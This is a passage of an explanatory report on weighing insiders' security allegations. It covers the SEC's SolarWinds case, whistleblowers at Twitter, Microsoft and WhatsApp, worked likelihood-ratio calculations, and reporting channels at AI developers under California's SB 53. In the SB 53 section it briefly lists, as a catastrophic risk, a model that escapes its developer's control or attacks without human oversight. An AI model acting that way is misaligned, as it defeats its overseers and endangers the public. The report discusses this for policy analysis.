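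| Press releases, blog posts and podcasts that praised the company's security | Dismissed | They were too general for a reasonable investor to rely on |
| Warnings about hacking in the company's filings before the attack | Dismissed | They described the danger plainly enough, and two incidents in 2020 did not oblige the company to update them |
| The company's announcements in December 2020 | Dismissed | They gave investors a fair picture of what the company knew so soon after discovering the attack |
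| Internal accounting controls | Dismissed | The law in question covers financial accounting, not cybersecurity |
| Procedures for passing important information to the people who write public disclosures | Dismissed | The company had such procedures, and staff can misjudge an incident without the procedures being defective |

The SEC used the same internal documents to support claims that survived and claims that failed. The outcome usually depended on the public statement it compared them with. A presentation calling access "inappropriate" directly contradicts a company's promise that employees get only the access they need. It barely contradicts an executive's statement on a podcast that the company takes security seriously, because a company can take security seriously and still have serious problems.

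Engelmayer found the evidence about access particularly strong. He wrote that the SEC had plausibly alleged misrepresentations in the Security Statement, many of them "flat falsehoods". He was describing what the allegations would amount to if true, before the defence had presented its evidence, so those two words could easily sound like a verdict if quoted alone.

He also rejected the argument that the Security Statement could not mislead investors because SolarWinds had written it for customers. Investors could read it on the company's website too. This matters when judging an AI developer's public claims, since a company may make its most specific security promises in a technical document rather than a press release.

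The ruling on accounting controls limited the use of internal warnings as evidence. US law requires public companies to have accounting controls that, among other things, stop people from using company assets without permission. The SEC argued that these assets included SolarWinds' software and networks. If the judge had agreed, an engineer's warning about weak passwords might have helped prove a violation even if the company had never promised anyone strong ones. He rejected the argument, so the SEC still needed a public statement to compare the warning with.

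In 2020, two SolarWinds customers separately reported suspicious activity involving Orion. The SEC alleged that a SolarWinds employee told the second customer that the company had not seen anything similar, then wrote to a colleague, "Well I just lied." Engelmayer still dismissed the claim that SolarWinds should have updated its warnings to investors after the two reports. The message was evidence that an employee had misled a customer, but it was much weaker evidence that anyone at SolarWinds understood the problem with Orion, which the company had been unable to identify.

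Engelmayer also wrote that the SEC's claims about the company's statements after the attack relied on "hindsight and speculation". Hindsight affects how people read private messages too. A manager who complained in November 2020 that the company was not security-minded may have been expressing a passing frustration, but anyone who reads the complaint today knows that SolarWinds announced a huge intrusion the next month.

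### The defence's answer

SolarWinds had said from the start that the SEC misread ordinary work. In its motion to dismiss, it argued that the employees' discussions showed "at most" that they were finding and correcting faults, according to The Stack's *SolarWinds accuses SEC of revictimization*. Security staff spend much of their time writing about what is wrong, so a company with a good security team may have far more alarming messages in its files than one where nobody looks for problems.

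This argument explains some of the messages better than others. If an engineer reports a weak server on Monday and closes the report on Thursday, the report is evidence of both a flaw and a working process. But the argument does not explain a weakness that staff described in 2018 and that had still not been fixed in 2019. Readers need the date of the repair to tell the two cases apart, and a quotation from the first message will not include it.

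SolarWinds also said that the SEC had confused different standards. The complaint cited an internal assessment in which SolarWinds lacked most of a long list of security controls. SolarWinds replied that the list belonged to a much more demanding programme for selling online services to the federal government, and that it had never claimed in its Security Statement to meet that programme's requirements. The framework mentioned in the Statement is a voluntary guide for organising security work. If SolarWinds was right, the assessment could be accurate and still not contradict the public promise.

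After the ruling, both sides exchanged documents and questioned witnesses under oath. In April 2025 SolarWinds and Brown asked for summary judgment, in which a judge decides the case without a trial because no important fact is in dispute. MLex's *SolarWinds moves for judgment against US SEC claims over cyberattack* (2025) quotes their central argument that, in a statement of undisputed facts agreed by both sides, the SEC "now admits that SolarWinds routinely implemented each of the challenged policies".

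That would be a large concession, because the SEC had accused the company of routinely failing to follow those policies. But the defence was paraphrasing the SEC's position, and in the same passage it said that the SEC "all but concedes" the point, which suggests that the SEC had not quite conceded it. In June the SEC still wanted a trial, arguing that SolarWinds had hidden "pervasively poor cybersecurity practices" (Corso, 2025, *SEC Calls For Trial In SolarWinds Data Breach Suit*).

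Both descriptions could be partly right. Suppose a company gives 97 per cent of its 2,000 employees exactly the access they need, and the other 60 have access they should not have. The company could fairly say that it routinely limits access, and an engineer who came across several of the 60 could honestly report that access was inappropriate. How serious the problem is depends on what those people could open, and even five would be too many if they could open the system that builds the company's software.

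Serrin Turner and Sean Berkowitz, who defended SolarWinds and Brown, discussed the evidence with Todd (2025) in *Litigators of the (Past) Week* after the case ended. Turner said the SEC had sifted through the daily messages of technical staff and treated discussions of risk "as if they were admissions of fraud". Berkowitz recalled questioning a self-described whistleblower who had worked in marketing and had publicly claimed to have warned SolarWinds about its security. Berkowitz said he showed the man documents that contradicted his public statements, then asked whether he had lacked enough information to support his allegations. The man replied, "This is becoming very apparent, yes."

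The exchange shows why a speaker's role matters. As a marketing employee, he could have heard accurate complaints from engineers, but he was badly placed to know whether they had since fixed the problem. His answer is also a sworn admission against his own interest, which makes it fairly convincing. It damages his reputation much more than the SEC's case, because the SEC's complaint relied mostly on what engineers and Brown had written.

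The engineers' testimony about their own words would be more important. Turner and Berkowitz do not describe it in the interview, and they had every reason to choose the testimony that most helped their side. Turner says only that the defence's written arguments show how the SEC mischaracterised the documents. The network engineer's deposition and the whole presentation would be better evidence of what the engineer meant by "not very secure" than either side's summary.

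Even an author's sworn explanation calls for some caution. An engineer questioned in 2024 about a presentation from 2018 may have forgotten the details, may still work for the company, and knows how much depends on the answer. Brown was even more closely aligned with the company, because SolarWinds paid all of Brown's legal costs. The original message is useful because its author wrote it before anyone knew about the attack or the lawsuit, while the later testimony let a hostile lawyer ask what the author meant. If they conflict, the messages sent in the following days are probably the best guide, because they show what the author and the recipients did about the problem at the time.

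### How the case ended

Engelmayer was due to hear arguments on summary judgment on 22 July 2025. On 2 July the two sides told him they had reached a settlement in principle and asked him to suspend all dates in the case, according to Bloomberg Government's *SEC Reaches Settlement With SolarWinds Over Sunburst Breach* (2025). He therefore never ruled on whether the evidence supported the remaining claim.

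On 20 November the SEC dropped the case. The SEC's *Joint Stipulation to Dismiss, and Releases* (2025) sets out the terms. The dismissal was "with prejudice", so the SEC cannot sue SolarWinds or Brown again over the same conduct. Neither side paid the other's costs. SolarWinds and Brown also gave up any right to recover their legal fees from the government or to sue the SEC over the investigation.

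The SEC gave almost no reasons for the dismissal. After summarising the history of the case, the agreement says that "in light of the foregoing, and in the exercise of its discretion" the agency considered dismissal appropriate. It adds that the decision does not necessarily reflect the SEC's position on any other case. The agency repeated both points in its public announcement, *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025). The agreement dates the original complaint ten days too early and Engelmayer's ruling a year too late, so a reader who relied on it alone would think that the judge had ruled after the defence asked for summary judgment.

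Turner believes the SEC dropped the case because its original allegations no longer matched the facts it had accepted. That may be correct, but it is one side's guess. The remaining claim was also hard to win. The SEC would have had to show that SolarWinds and Brown at least carelessly misled investors with the Security Statement. Morrison Foerster's *The SEC Backs Down in Landmark Cybersecurity Enforcement Case Against SolarWinds*, a law firm's analysis, points out that Brown had not drafted the statement and that the company published it almost a year before its shares went on sale. The SEC's leadership had also changed since 2023, and the new officials may have had other priorities, though the agency was still asking for a trial in June 2025.

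No judge or jury decided whether SolarWinds's Security Statement was true, so the dismissal is not a finding that the company had good security. SolarWinds won its legal arguments on most of the claims. The only ruling on the Security Statement claim went against the company, and it rested on allegations that Engelmayer had to accept as true.

The case does not vindicate the employees whose warnings the SEC quoted, either. The agency investigated for two years and litigated for about two more, but it never proved in court that the warnings were accurate and showed widespread failures. Still, most of its claims failed for reasons unrelated to the warnings' accuracy. For example, Engelmayer ruled that a law on accounting did not cover cybersecurity, and he did not have to decide whether the engineer was right about the VPN to reach that ruling.

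The case may make future warnings harder to find. Turner said lawyers were now asking whether companies should supervise what their security staff write, so that regulators could not misread it. He thought some supervision was advisable but warned that too much would discourage honest discussion. If AI developers supervise this writing, their employees may raise the most serious problems by phone instead. An investigator who finds no written warning at such a company will learn less from that than they would have ten years earlier.

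### Reading a leaked message

Suppose a reporter obtains a message from inside a frontier developer that reads, "Half the company can get at the weights. This is insane." The message seems to confirm what Saunders told the Senate about GPT-4, but the facts needed to check that are probably in the surrounding messages.

The reporter should first find out which system the author meant. Developers train many models, and "the weights" might be those of a small experimental model that the company planned to publish. The channel name or project title may be enough to tell. The assessment in the SolarWinds complaint shows how easily outsiders can confuse two things that sound alike, even with subpoenas and years to study the documents.

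A message's date matters because access changes quickly. A message from the week before a model's release may describe a temporary arrangement, while the same words in three messages over eight months would suggest that nobody had fixed the problem. The reporter also needs the date to find out which employees, rules and models the company had at the time.

A message from the engineer who manages the permissions is strong evidence, especially with a list attached, while the same message from someone in marketing may only repeat a rumour. But job titles can mislead, because a researcher who managed to open the file knows more about it than a security chief who has only read a summary.

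The reply to an internal warning often matters more than the warning itself. "That's the test copy, the real one is locked down" would remove most of the concern if true. "Good catch, closing it now" would confirm the weakness but suggest that it did not last long. "We know, but we can't slow down the launch" would confirm both the weakness and a decision to leave it open. OpenAI executives reportedly gave the two employees who warned about monitoring an answer close to this last one. The lack of a written reply is hard to interpret, since someone may have answered the sender in person.

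Finally, the reporter should check whether the message contradicts a public statement from the same period. For example, a November 2026 message linking to model weights in OpenAI's shared code repository would contradict what the company said that month. A message that contradicts nothing the company has said can still reveal a dangerous weakness, but it does not show that the company misled anyone.

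## How much an insider's claim should change one's estimate

The SolarWinds case ended without a ruling on whether the engineers' warnings were accurate. Insiders have made similar accusations against Twitter, Microsoft, WhatsApp and many government contractors. Courts have rarely decided whether those insiders were right, but outside evidence often supports part of what they said. Their record is still worth considering when deciding how much a new claim should change one's estimate.

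### Whistleblowers at Twitter, Microsoft and WhatsApp

Twitter fired its head of security, Peiter Zatko, in January 2022. He filed a complaint with US agencies in July, and the press made it public in August. According to ASIS International, he alleged among other things that the Indian government had forced Twitter to hire one of its agents. In September he told senators that poor security left Twitter open to "teenagers, thieves and spies" (Fortune, 2022), and that its leaders had ignored the company's engineers partly because their incentives favoured profit.

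Some of Zatko's claims were easy to believe because hackers had already taken over famous Twitter accounts to promote a cryptocurrency scam, and Saudi Arabia had recruited Twitter employees as spies. But both incidents were public, so they do not show that Zatko had discovered anything new.

A second whistleblower's account is better support. In a letter urging the Federal Trade Commission to investigate, US Senator Blumenthal (2023) described this person's claim that any Twitter engineer could impersonate any user through a program once called "GodMode". When someone raised the risk, Twitter allegedly renamed the code and left the weakness in place. The senator called the complaint "compelling and corroborating", but he had not tested it. Zatko's accusations were already public, so the two accounts may not be fully independent.

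BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported that the FTC opened an inquiry after Zatko's complaint and later widened it to cover Elon Musk's changes at the company. Former security executives testified under oath. One of them said that about half of the controls in the security programme had no one responsible for them, according to Morris (2023), in *Another Elon Musk book dropped on Tuesday*. That testimony does not directly confirm Zatko's complaint, because the witness blamed the mass departures after Musk's takeover in October 2022, nine months after Zatko had left. His general picture has held up fairly well, but no public ruling supports his allegation about the Indian agent.

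Andrew Harris has the best record of these insiders. ProPublica reported in 2024 that Harris, while working for Microsoft, had found a serious weakness in a login program. An intruder who had broken into a customer's own servers could copy a key from the program, then use it to forge passes to the customer's cloud accounts and leave almost no trace. He says he pressed Microsoft for years to warn customers, and he left in August 2020. Four months later the SolarWinds attack became public, and the Russian hackers turned out to have used this weakness. Microsoft then advised customers to turn off the convenience feature he had wanted them to turn off three years earlier.

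Other people have confirmed much of his story. His former boss confirmed sending him to the team that handles reports of flaws. Three colleagues remembered him complaining at the time, and an IT official at the New York Police Department confirmed meeting with him about the flaw. The security firm CyberArk publicly described the same weakness in 2017, apparently without knowing of his work. Microsoft did not dispute ProPublica's findings.

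The evidence about Microsoft's motives is weaker. Andrew Harris says a product manager told him that his fix could make the company lose a huge government contract and an advantage over a rival. The manager did not return ProPublica's calls, and the colleagues knew of the conversation only from Harris. Harris himself says the team that reviewed the flaw had a technical reason for leaving it, since an attacker would first have to break into the customer's servers. Researchers at other companies also dismissed the flaw when CyberArk told them about it. So Harris was right about the flaw and its danger, but Microsoft may have left it open partly because of a misjudgement that many specialists shared.

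Attaullah Baig, who says he was WhatsApp's head of security, sued its owner, Meta, in September 2025, and his claims remain undecided. Bloomberg Government's *Ousted WhatsApp Security Exec Sues Meta After Whistleblowing* (2025) covers his allegations that 1,500 engineers had unrestricted access to user data, and that Meta fired him less than two months after he told Mark Zuckerberg he had gone to the SEC. Meta says it fired him for poor performance. Baig also alleged that hackers took over roughly 100,000 accounts a day in 2022, and *Lawsuit About WhatsApp Security* (Schneier, 2025) repeats that figure. Meta's records could confirm or refute both of Baig's numbers.

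The court has not ruled on whether Baig's security claims are true. A judge dismissed his suit in March 2026 but allowed him to file again. According to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Defeats Ex-Cybersecurity Leader’s Retaliation Lawsuit* (2026), he had not adequately alleged that he reported violations of the SEC's rules on disclosing cybersecurity problems. Kim (2026), in *Meta Ends WhatsApp Security Head's Retaliation Suit For Now*, explains that his reports also did not relate to internal accounting controls. The distinction between cybersecurity and accounting controls had also hurt the SEC's case against SolarWinds. Baig has since filed a fourth version of his complaint. Law360's *Meta Wants Ex-WhatsApp Security Head's Suit Axed For Good* reports that Meta has asked the judge to dismiss it permanently, arguing in part that it does not show that the managers responsible knew about his protected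 reports. Meta could win on that point even if all 1,500 engineers had the access he describes.

Another WhatsApp case is closer to the anonymous accounts from AI developers. Users sued Meta, relying on unnamed whistleblowers' claims about access to private messages. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit because the users gave no facts showing how the informants knew, according to National Law Review's *ANONYMOUS AND UNSUBSTANTIATED* (2026). If an informant's knowledge was not first-hand, Lin wanted an explanation of why it was "otherwise plausibly inferred to be reliable". But she refused to impose sanctions, because Meta's evidence did not rule out that the whistleblowers were right, according to Courthouse News' *WhatsApp dodges lawsuit over message privacy*. WhatsApp called the lawsuit "a complete work of fiction", a much stronger claim than her ruling supports. The users filed a new version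 in August 2026, according to MLex's *Plaintiffs file amended US privacy claims against Meta* (2026).

### What cybersecurity settlements prove

The False Claims Act makes anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for payment to the US government liable for triple damages. An insider can sue on the government's behalf and typically keeps 15 to 30 per cent of the proceeds. The Act can apply to security when a contract requires certain protections and the contractor falsely says it has them. The government does not have to show that anyone broke in. Hogan Lovells (2026) notes that the government relies mainly on whistleblowers' suits for settlements in these cases and seldom takes a case through litigation.

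Cybersecurity settlement totals have grown. whistleblower.law's *$11.25 Million FCA Settlement Underscores Cybersecurity Compliance is a DOJ Priority* lists only two known cases from before the government began an initiative in 2021. One, against Cisco, took eight years to settle for $8.6 million. Data Protection Report's *The DOJ's Civil Cyber-Fraud Initiative Lives On* (2026) reports nine settlements worth $52 million in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025. More have followed, including one for $507,144 with a Navy contractor in June 2026, described in Sidley's *DOJ Reaches $507,144 Settlement with Defense Contractor* (2026).

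The Georgia Tech case shows how little a settlement can establish. Two former members of the university's cybersecurity team sued in 2022, and the government later took over part of the case. It alleged that a laboratory doing sensitive cyber-defence research had failed to run anti-virus tools until December 2021, and that the university had sent the Defense Department a security score of 98 for a "fictitious" computing environment. The university's research corporation agreed to pay $875,000, and the two whistleblowers received $201,250 of it, according to the Department of Justice's *Georgia Tech Research Corporation Agrees to Pay $875,000*.

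The corporation "strictly denies" the allegations in its *Settlement Agreement* with the Department of Justice, and the government does not concede that they were unfounded. An innocent defendant might pay $875,000 to avoid a trial that would cost more. The amount was also smaller than observers expected, and Report on Research Compliance's *GA Tech 'Worked Hard to Educate' DOJ* (2025) compares it with $1.25 million from Penn State. Still, government lawyers investigated the allegations and chose to pursue them, which makes it fairly likely that something was wrong. The settlement is weaker evidence for any single allegation, and it is not evidence that someone stole the research.

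Most whistleblowers who sue under the False Claims Act get nothing. The law firm Kramer Levin's *Digging Into FCA Stats, Part 2* found that defendants paid nothing in 76 per cent of the whistleblower suits resolved in fiscal 2010, and in 61 per cent of those resolved in the first half of fiscal 2020. These figures cover every kind of alleged fraud, and health care accounts for most of the money recovered under the Act.

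A whistleblower's claim may be accurate even if the suit ends without payment. Whistleblowers lose most of the cases that the Justice Department declines to join (Kramer Levin, *What New Data on FCA Enforcement Tells Us*). Over roughly a decade, those cases produced only 7 per cent of the money the government recovered from whistleblower suits (HSF Kramer, *Digging Into FCA Stats, Part 3*, 2021). The department might be good at spotting weak cases, but Engstrom (2013), in *Public Regulation of Private Enforcement*, found substantial evidence that its choices also depend on its resources and on who the defendant is. An engineer with an accurate complaint against a powerful company could therefore lose because the government didn't join the case.

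### How often companies confirm internal reports

Companies investigate far more complaints than courts do. The largest collection of results comes from NAVEX, which sells reporting systems. Its *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* covers 2.37 million reports that 4,052 organisations received in 2025. Of the allegations it resolved, the median organisation found 44 per cent at least partly correct. The median was 50 per cent for reports from people who gave their names and 34 per cent for anonymous reports.

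Anonymous reporters may be less accurate, or their claims may be harder to confirm. An investigator can ask a named engineer which server she meant, but in the median organisation only 31 per cent of anonymous reporters returned to the reporting system to follow up.

Investigators seem to confirm security complaints more often than most. They confirmed 74 per cent of the database's reports about data privacy and 73 per cent of those about confidential information. These figures pool all reports, so they give large organisations more weight than the 44 per cent median does and are not directly comparable with it. The privacy category also includes lost data and people's requests about their own records. Many of the confirmed reports may therefore concern routine events that nobody would dispute, such as an email sent to the wrong customer, unlike an accusation that managers knowingly left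 model weights exposed.

Companies confirmed only 16 per cent of complaints about retaliation. This figure is a poor guide to how many of those complaints were true, because a manager's motive is hard to prove and companies are reluctant to find that they punished someone for speaking up.

NAVEX also leaves out reports that investigators closed for lack of information. Suppose a company confirms 44 reports, rejects 56 and finds another 30 too vague to decide. NAVEX's method gives a rate of 44 per cent, but the company has confirmed only 34 per cent of the reports it received. Many public statements about AI developers' security would also be too vague to decide.

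### Why the known cases are a biased sample

Andrew Harris became famous because Russian hackers used the flaw he had found. If they had chosen another route, his warning might have been just as correct, but ProPublica might never have heard of him. An engineer who warns of a catastrophe that never comes rarely gets a long article. Well-known cases therefore make whistleblowers look more accurate than they are.

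Claims must pass through even more filters to end in a settlement. The employer must have a government contract, the insider must find a lawyer, and the case usually needs the Justice Department's help. Whistleblowers filed 1,297 suits in fiscal 2025, according to the Department of Justice's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*. Calculating a success rate from the nine settlements would require knowing how many suits concerned security.

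Some of the bias makes insiders look less reliable than they are, because the public record omits correct warnings that led companies to fix flaws promptly. Those warnings produce no scandal or lawsuit. Nobody knows how many there are, so the famous cases can't provide a reliable estimate of how likely the next whistleblower is to be right.

### Calculating the effect of a complaint

The likelihood ratio avoids the need for such a percentage. It is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. To use it, one estimates the odds that the claim is true before hearing the evidence, then multiplies those odds by the ratio, so a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

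In an example with invented numbers, a firm has 1,000 staff, and a reader thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that its security is poor. If security is sound, each employee has a 0.2 per cent chance of complaining publicly, perhaps through a misunderstanding or a grudge. If security is poor, the chance is 1 per cent. Each employee decides independently.

At the sound firm, the probability that nobody complains is 0.998 to the power of 1,000, or about 0.14, so the probability of at least one complaint is about 0.86. At the poor firm it is nearly 1. The ratio of these two probabilities is about 1.16, so a complaint raises the odds that security is poor from 0.67 to 0.77, and the reader's estimate from 40 per cent to about 44. Any given employee is five times as likely to complain if security is poor, but a complaint hardly changes the estimate because a firm of this size will probably produce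 one even if its security is sound.

At least five complaints would be much better evidence. The probability of receiving that many is 0.05 at the sound firm and 0.97 at the poor one, a ratio of about 18. This raises the odds that a firm has poor security to about 12 to 1, and the estimate to about 92 per cent.

That result depends on the five sources being independent. If four of them heard the story from the fifth, the reader has learned only that at least one person complained, and the estimate falls to about 44 per cent. Even a modest chance of repetition lowers the estimate considerably. Suppose that at either firm, once anyone complains, there is a 30 per cent chance that colleagues repeat the story until reporters have five sources. Five sources would then appear with probability 0.30 at the sound firm and 0.98 at the poor one. The ratio drops to 3.3 and the estimate to 69 per cent.

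### Which assumptions matter most

| Evidence and assumptions | Probability if security is sound | Probability if it is poor | Likelihood ratio | A 40 per cent estimate becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one complaint | 0.86 | Nearly 1 | 1.16 | 44 per cent |
| At least five complaints | 0.05 | 0.97 | 18 | 92 per cent |
| At least five, but the firm has 4,000 staff | 0.90 | Nearly 1 | 1.11 | 43 per cent |
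| At least five, but 0.5 per cent of staff complain even when security is sound | 0.56 | 0.97 | 1.7 | 54 per cent |
| At least one, but fear cuts both rates to a tenth | 0.18 | 0.63 | 3.5 | 70 per cent |
| Exactly five complaints | 0.036 | 0.037 | 1.04 | 41 per cent |

How much complaints should change one's estimate depends most on how many a sound firm would produce. If a sound firm averages two complaints per 1,000 staff, five would be surprising at a firm of 1,000 but not at a firm of 4,000, which would average eight. Frontier developers employ thousands of people, many of whom hold strong views about AI, so a handful of general complaints about one developer is weak evidence. A single complaint counts for more where hardly anyone dares to speak.

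The reader's first estimate matters too, though less. Someone who began at 10 per cent would reach about 67 per cent after at least five independent complaints. The first estimate should come from something other than the complaints, such as outside ratings or the record of similar companies. NAVEX's 44 per cent is unsuitable because it is the share of reports that proved correct. Multiplying it by the ratio for the same report would count that report twice.

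Whether the count is "at least five" or exactly five also makes a large difference. "At least five" is accurate when a reporter publishes after finding five sources and does not look for a sixth. With a public list that any employee can sign, readers see the whole total. A sound firm in the example averages two complaints and a poor one ten, so a total of exactly five is about equally likely at either and should barely change the estimate.

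By the same arithmetic, complete silence would be about 3,000 times as likely at the sound firm. Nobody should believe that figure, because the example treats each person's decision as separate. OpenAI's employees were nearly silent in 2023, under its old exit agreements. A contract or a frightening dismissal can silence hundreds of people at once, and a rumour can set several of them talking. Counts of complaints, whether high or low, are therefore less informative than the calculation suggests.

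A specific first-hand claim can change an estimate more than a number of general complaints. Suppose an engineer says she used an ordinary account on 3 March to copy part of a model's weights to her laptop, and names the server. At a firm with sound security, she would have to be lying about something the logs could disprove, or badly confused about what she had copied. Suppose the chance that anyone makes such a claim is 1 per cent at a sound firm and 30 per cent at a poor one. The claim is then 30 times as likely at a poor firm, so it raises a 40 per cent estimate that the firm's security is poor to 95 per cent, slightly higher than at least five independent but general complaints would.

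### Ranking the claims about AI developers

The ratio only makes sense for a definite claim. A useful one here is that OpenAI employees who lacked permission could have copied the weights of one of its best models at some time between 2022 and mid-2024. Nobody has the data to quantify the evidence for this claim reliably, but the method still helps to order the insider accounts.

William Saunders's testimony ranks highest. The senators had invited critics of the industry, so they were likely to hear some complaint however good security was, but much less likely to hear that hundreds of engineers could have stolen GPT-4. If that was false, Saunders either misled the Senate under his own name or misunderstood what the flaws exposed. A misunderstanding is easier to imagine, since he did not explain how he knew and may have meant only that engineers could reach the file. His statement should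 still raise a doubtful reader's estimate considerably, and it would raise it further if he had given a month and named a system.

One story from the Gladstone AI interviews ranks next. A former OpenAI researcher described two flaws that together could have let a thief reach the weights and remove them unnoticed. His account addresses the claim directly and in more detail than Saunders's, but it ranks lower because he is anonymous, the account is undated, and he learned of one flaw from other people. The two accounts may not be independent, so a reader should not multiply their ratios.

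Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2023 memo ranks third. He had little to gain by writing it, so he was probably sincere. But he argued that OpenAI could not stop foreign actors, and a well-informed employee at almost any AI developer could have written that in 2023. Anthropic still said much the same of the whole industry in 2026. He might well have written it even if only six administrators could open the weights, so his claim is weak evidence about what ordinary employees could do. If the full memo describes a particular flaw, it could rank first.

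The rest of the Gladstone interviews should change one's estimate the least, because the interviewers could have found "many" worried insiders whether a company was well defended or careless. The likelihood ratio is probably not far above 1.

The order changes if the claim is that OpenAI's managers resented security warnings. Aschenbrenner then moves to the top, because he describes his own treatment and OpenAI accepts that he raised concerns. Saunders said only that the company had not made security a priority, which judges managers' choices but doesn't describe how they treated anyone.

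## Where an insider can take a security claim and who can act on it

Saunders and Aschenbrenner would have been easier to believe if they had published dates, documents and the names of systems, but doing so could have breached their confidentiality agreements. Insiders can share such details more safely with someone who has a legal right to receive them. Whether the law then protects their jobs often depends more on whether the weakness breaks a rule or a promise than on how dangerous it is. US law has few rules on how a company must guard its own models, so a serious weakness may break none of them.

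### Company channels

Most employees start with a manager or the security team. If that fails, OpenAI staff can use the channels in the company's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), which covers employees, interns, agents and outside workers. One channel, the Integrity Line, accepts anonymous reports. OpenAI introduced the line in April 2024, the month it dismissed Aschenbrenner, so he could not have used it for his 2023 memo.

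OpenAI handles misconduct reports and AI safety concerns differently. It aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days and normally gives an update within 30 days. For a safety concern, the compliance team checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. The team can take the matter to senior leaders or a board committee, but OpenAI does not consider this process a formal investigation and sets no deadline for it.

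A security weakness could count as either misconduct or a safety concern. The policy lists bypassing access controls as misconduct, so an engineer who reports a colleague for doing so could expect an investigation. But an engineer who reports only that someone could bypass them has not accused anyone of breaking a rule. If the compliance team treats that report as a safety concern, it may close the matter once it finds that senior managers knew about the flaw and accepted it.

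The policy also makes it risky to collect evidence. It counts taking documents outside OpenAI's IT systems as misconduct unless the law protects it, so an employee who keeps an access log at home to support a report could be investigated. OpenAI does promise that staff may go to an outside authority without telling the company first. Its examples of such authorities include Congress, the SEC and the California Attorney General, but not journalists or private evaluators such as METR.

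OpenAI's policy is the most comprehensive at any frontier AI company, according to AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). AIWI, a nonprofit that supports insiders at AI companies, had reviewed the previous version and sent OpenAI its findings, so it was partly judging its own suggestions. AIWI also had little to compare the policy with. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), a survey of developers, OpenAI pointed to a public policy, while Anthropic and xAI said theirs were not public.

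Anthropic has published a narrower policy, which AIWI says covers only suspected breaches of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. Outside evaluators can apparently use it too. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* also mentions an emergency alert system and a general forum for safety concerns. Anthropic does not require its current protections to stop sophisticated insiders, so a flaw that only such a person could exploit might not count as a breach.

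People inside the company can read the logs and close a flaw the same day, which no regulator can do. But an internal investigator works for the same employer as the manager who may have ignored the problem.

### California's SB 53

SB 53, a California law on the most capable AI models, took effect in January 2026. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes its approach as letting companies design their own safety practices while government bodies check the companies' claims. The law imposes the most duties on "large frontier developers", which have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. In January 2026, OpenAI was the only company publicly known to meet both tests, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. Others may have met them since.

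An employee can use the law in two ways. The simpler is to report that the company has broken it. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large developer must publish a framework that describes, among other things, its cybersecurity "practices to secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer" by insiders or outsiders. The law sets no minimum for those practices, but the developer must follow its own framework and may not make materially false statements about doing so. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation. California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a violation to a government agency or a superior.

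The employee's protection therefore depends on what the company promised. If a developer promises an alert for every large transfer of weights but has none, it has broken the law. If it promises only to monitor its systems appropriately, its engineers may have nothing illegal to report. The duty to describe protections covers only weights, so an employee who finds training methods exposed would need to point to some other broken rule.

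The second way is to report a danger that breaks no law, but only covered employees are protected when they do this. A covered employee is "an employee responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Stealing weights counts as such an incident if it leads to death, injury or loss of property. The Institute for Law & AI thinks a court could read the definition to include everyone with some responsibility for information security, or only a few members of a safety team. The definition leaves out contractors. Late amendments narrowed who was eligible, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025).

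The covered employee also needs reasonable cause to believe that there is a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines this as "a foreseeable and material risk" that the developer's activities will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident the model must do at least one of these things:

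- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or a crime such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight
- escape the control of its developer or user.

Theft of the model is not on the list. If a foreign state's hackers stole a model and directed its attacks themselves, even enormous damage might not qualify. But the developer's activities include storing the model, so careless storage could count if the model would give a thief expert help with a biological weapon. Anthropic adopted its ASL-3 protections in 2025 because it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would give people significant help with such weapons. A similar finding by the developer would greatly strengthen an employee's case.

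Large developers must also offer "a reasonable internal process through which a covered employee may anonymously disclose information". They must give the employee who made the disclosure monthly updates and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter, leaving out any officer or director accused in a report. This should make it easier in future to establish whether a board knew of a warning.

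California's law gives the state limited power to act on a report. The Institute for Law & AI points out that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when there is a danger but no violation. Companies report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which has no clear power to make them change anything. They have to report a theft of model weights only if it causes death or injury, so a spy could steal a company's best model without the company having to report it. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says that California unveiled proposals in November 2026 to add independent monitors at AI developers.

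The protection against retaliation is stronger. Employees only have to show that their report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way without the report. A court can order temporary relief while the case continues. But the state's own fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, a small sum for a company of this size.

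The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier AI laws. New York's older whistleblower law already protects workers, including contractors, who report a danger to public health or safety, even if no law has been broken. Two people with the same evidence about the same company may therefore have different rights in San Francisco and New York.

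### Aschenbrenner's memo under SB 53

If SB 53 had been in force in 2023, it probably would not have clearly protected Aschenbrenner's memo. He did have a good argument that he was a covered employee, because he worked on controlling advanced AI. Board members also arguably had authority over him, which would make them permitted recipients.

In the memo, he warned that foreign actors could steal weights and algorithmic secrets. To show a catastrophic risk, he would have needed to explain how a stolen model could lead to one of the listed disasters, which was harder with the models of 2023. To show a violation, he would have needed to identify a published promise that OpenAI was breaking. A warning that OpenAI's security would not stop China would not meet that test if the company had never promised to stop China.

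He says OpenAI fired him, rather than warning him again, because it had already warned him over the memo. If a court accepted that account and found that the memo qualified, the memo would be a contributing factor in his dismissal, even if the alleged leak was the main reason. OpenAI would then have to prove that it would have fired him for the leak anyway. SB 53 would not have protected his decision to send the other document to three outside researchers, since they were neither officials nor his superiors.

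### The proposed federal law

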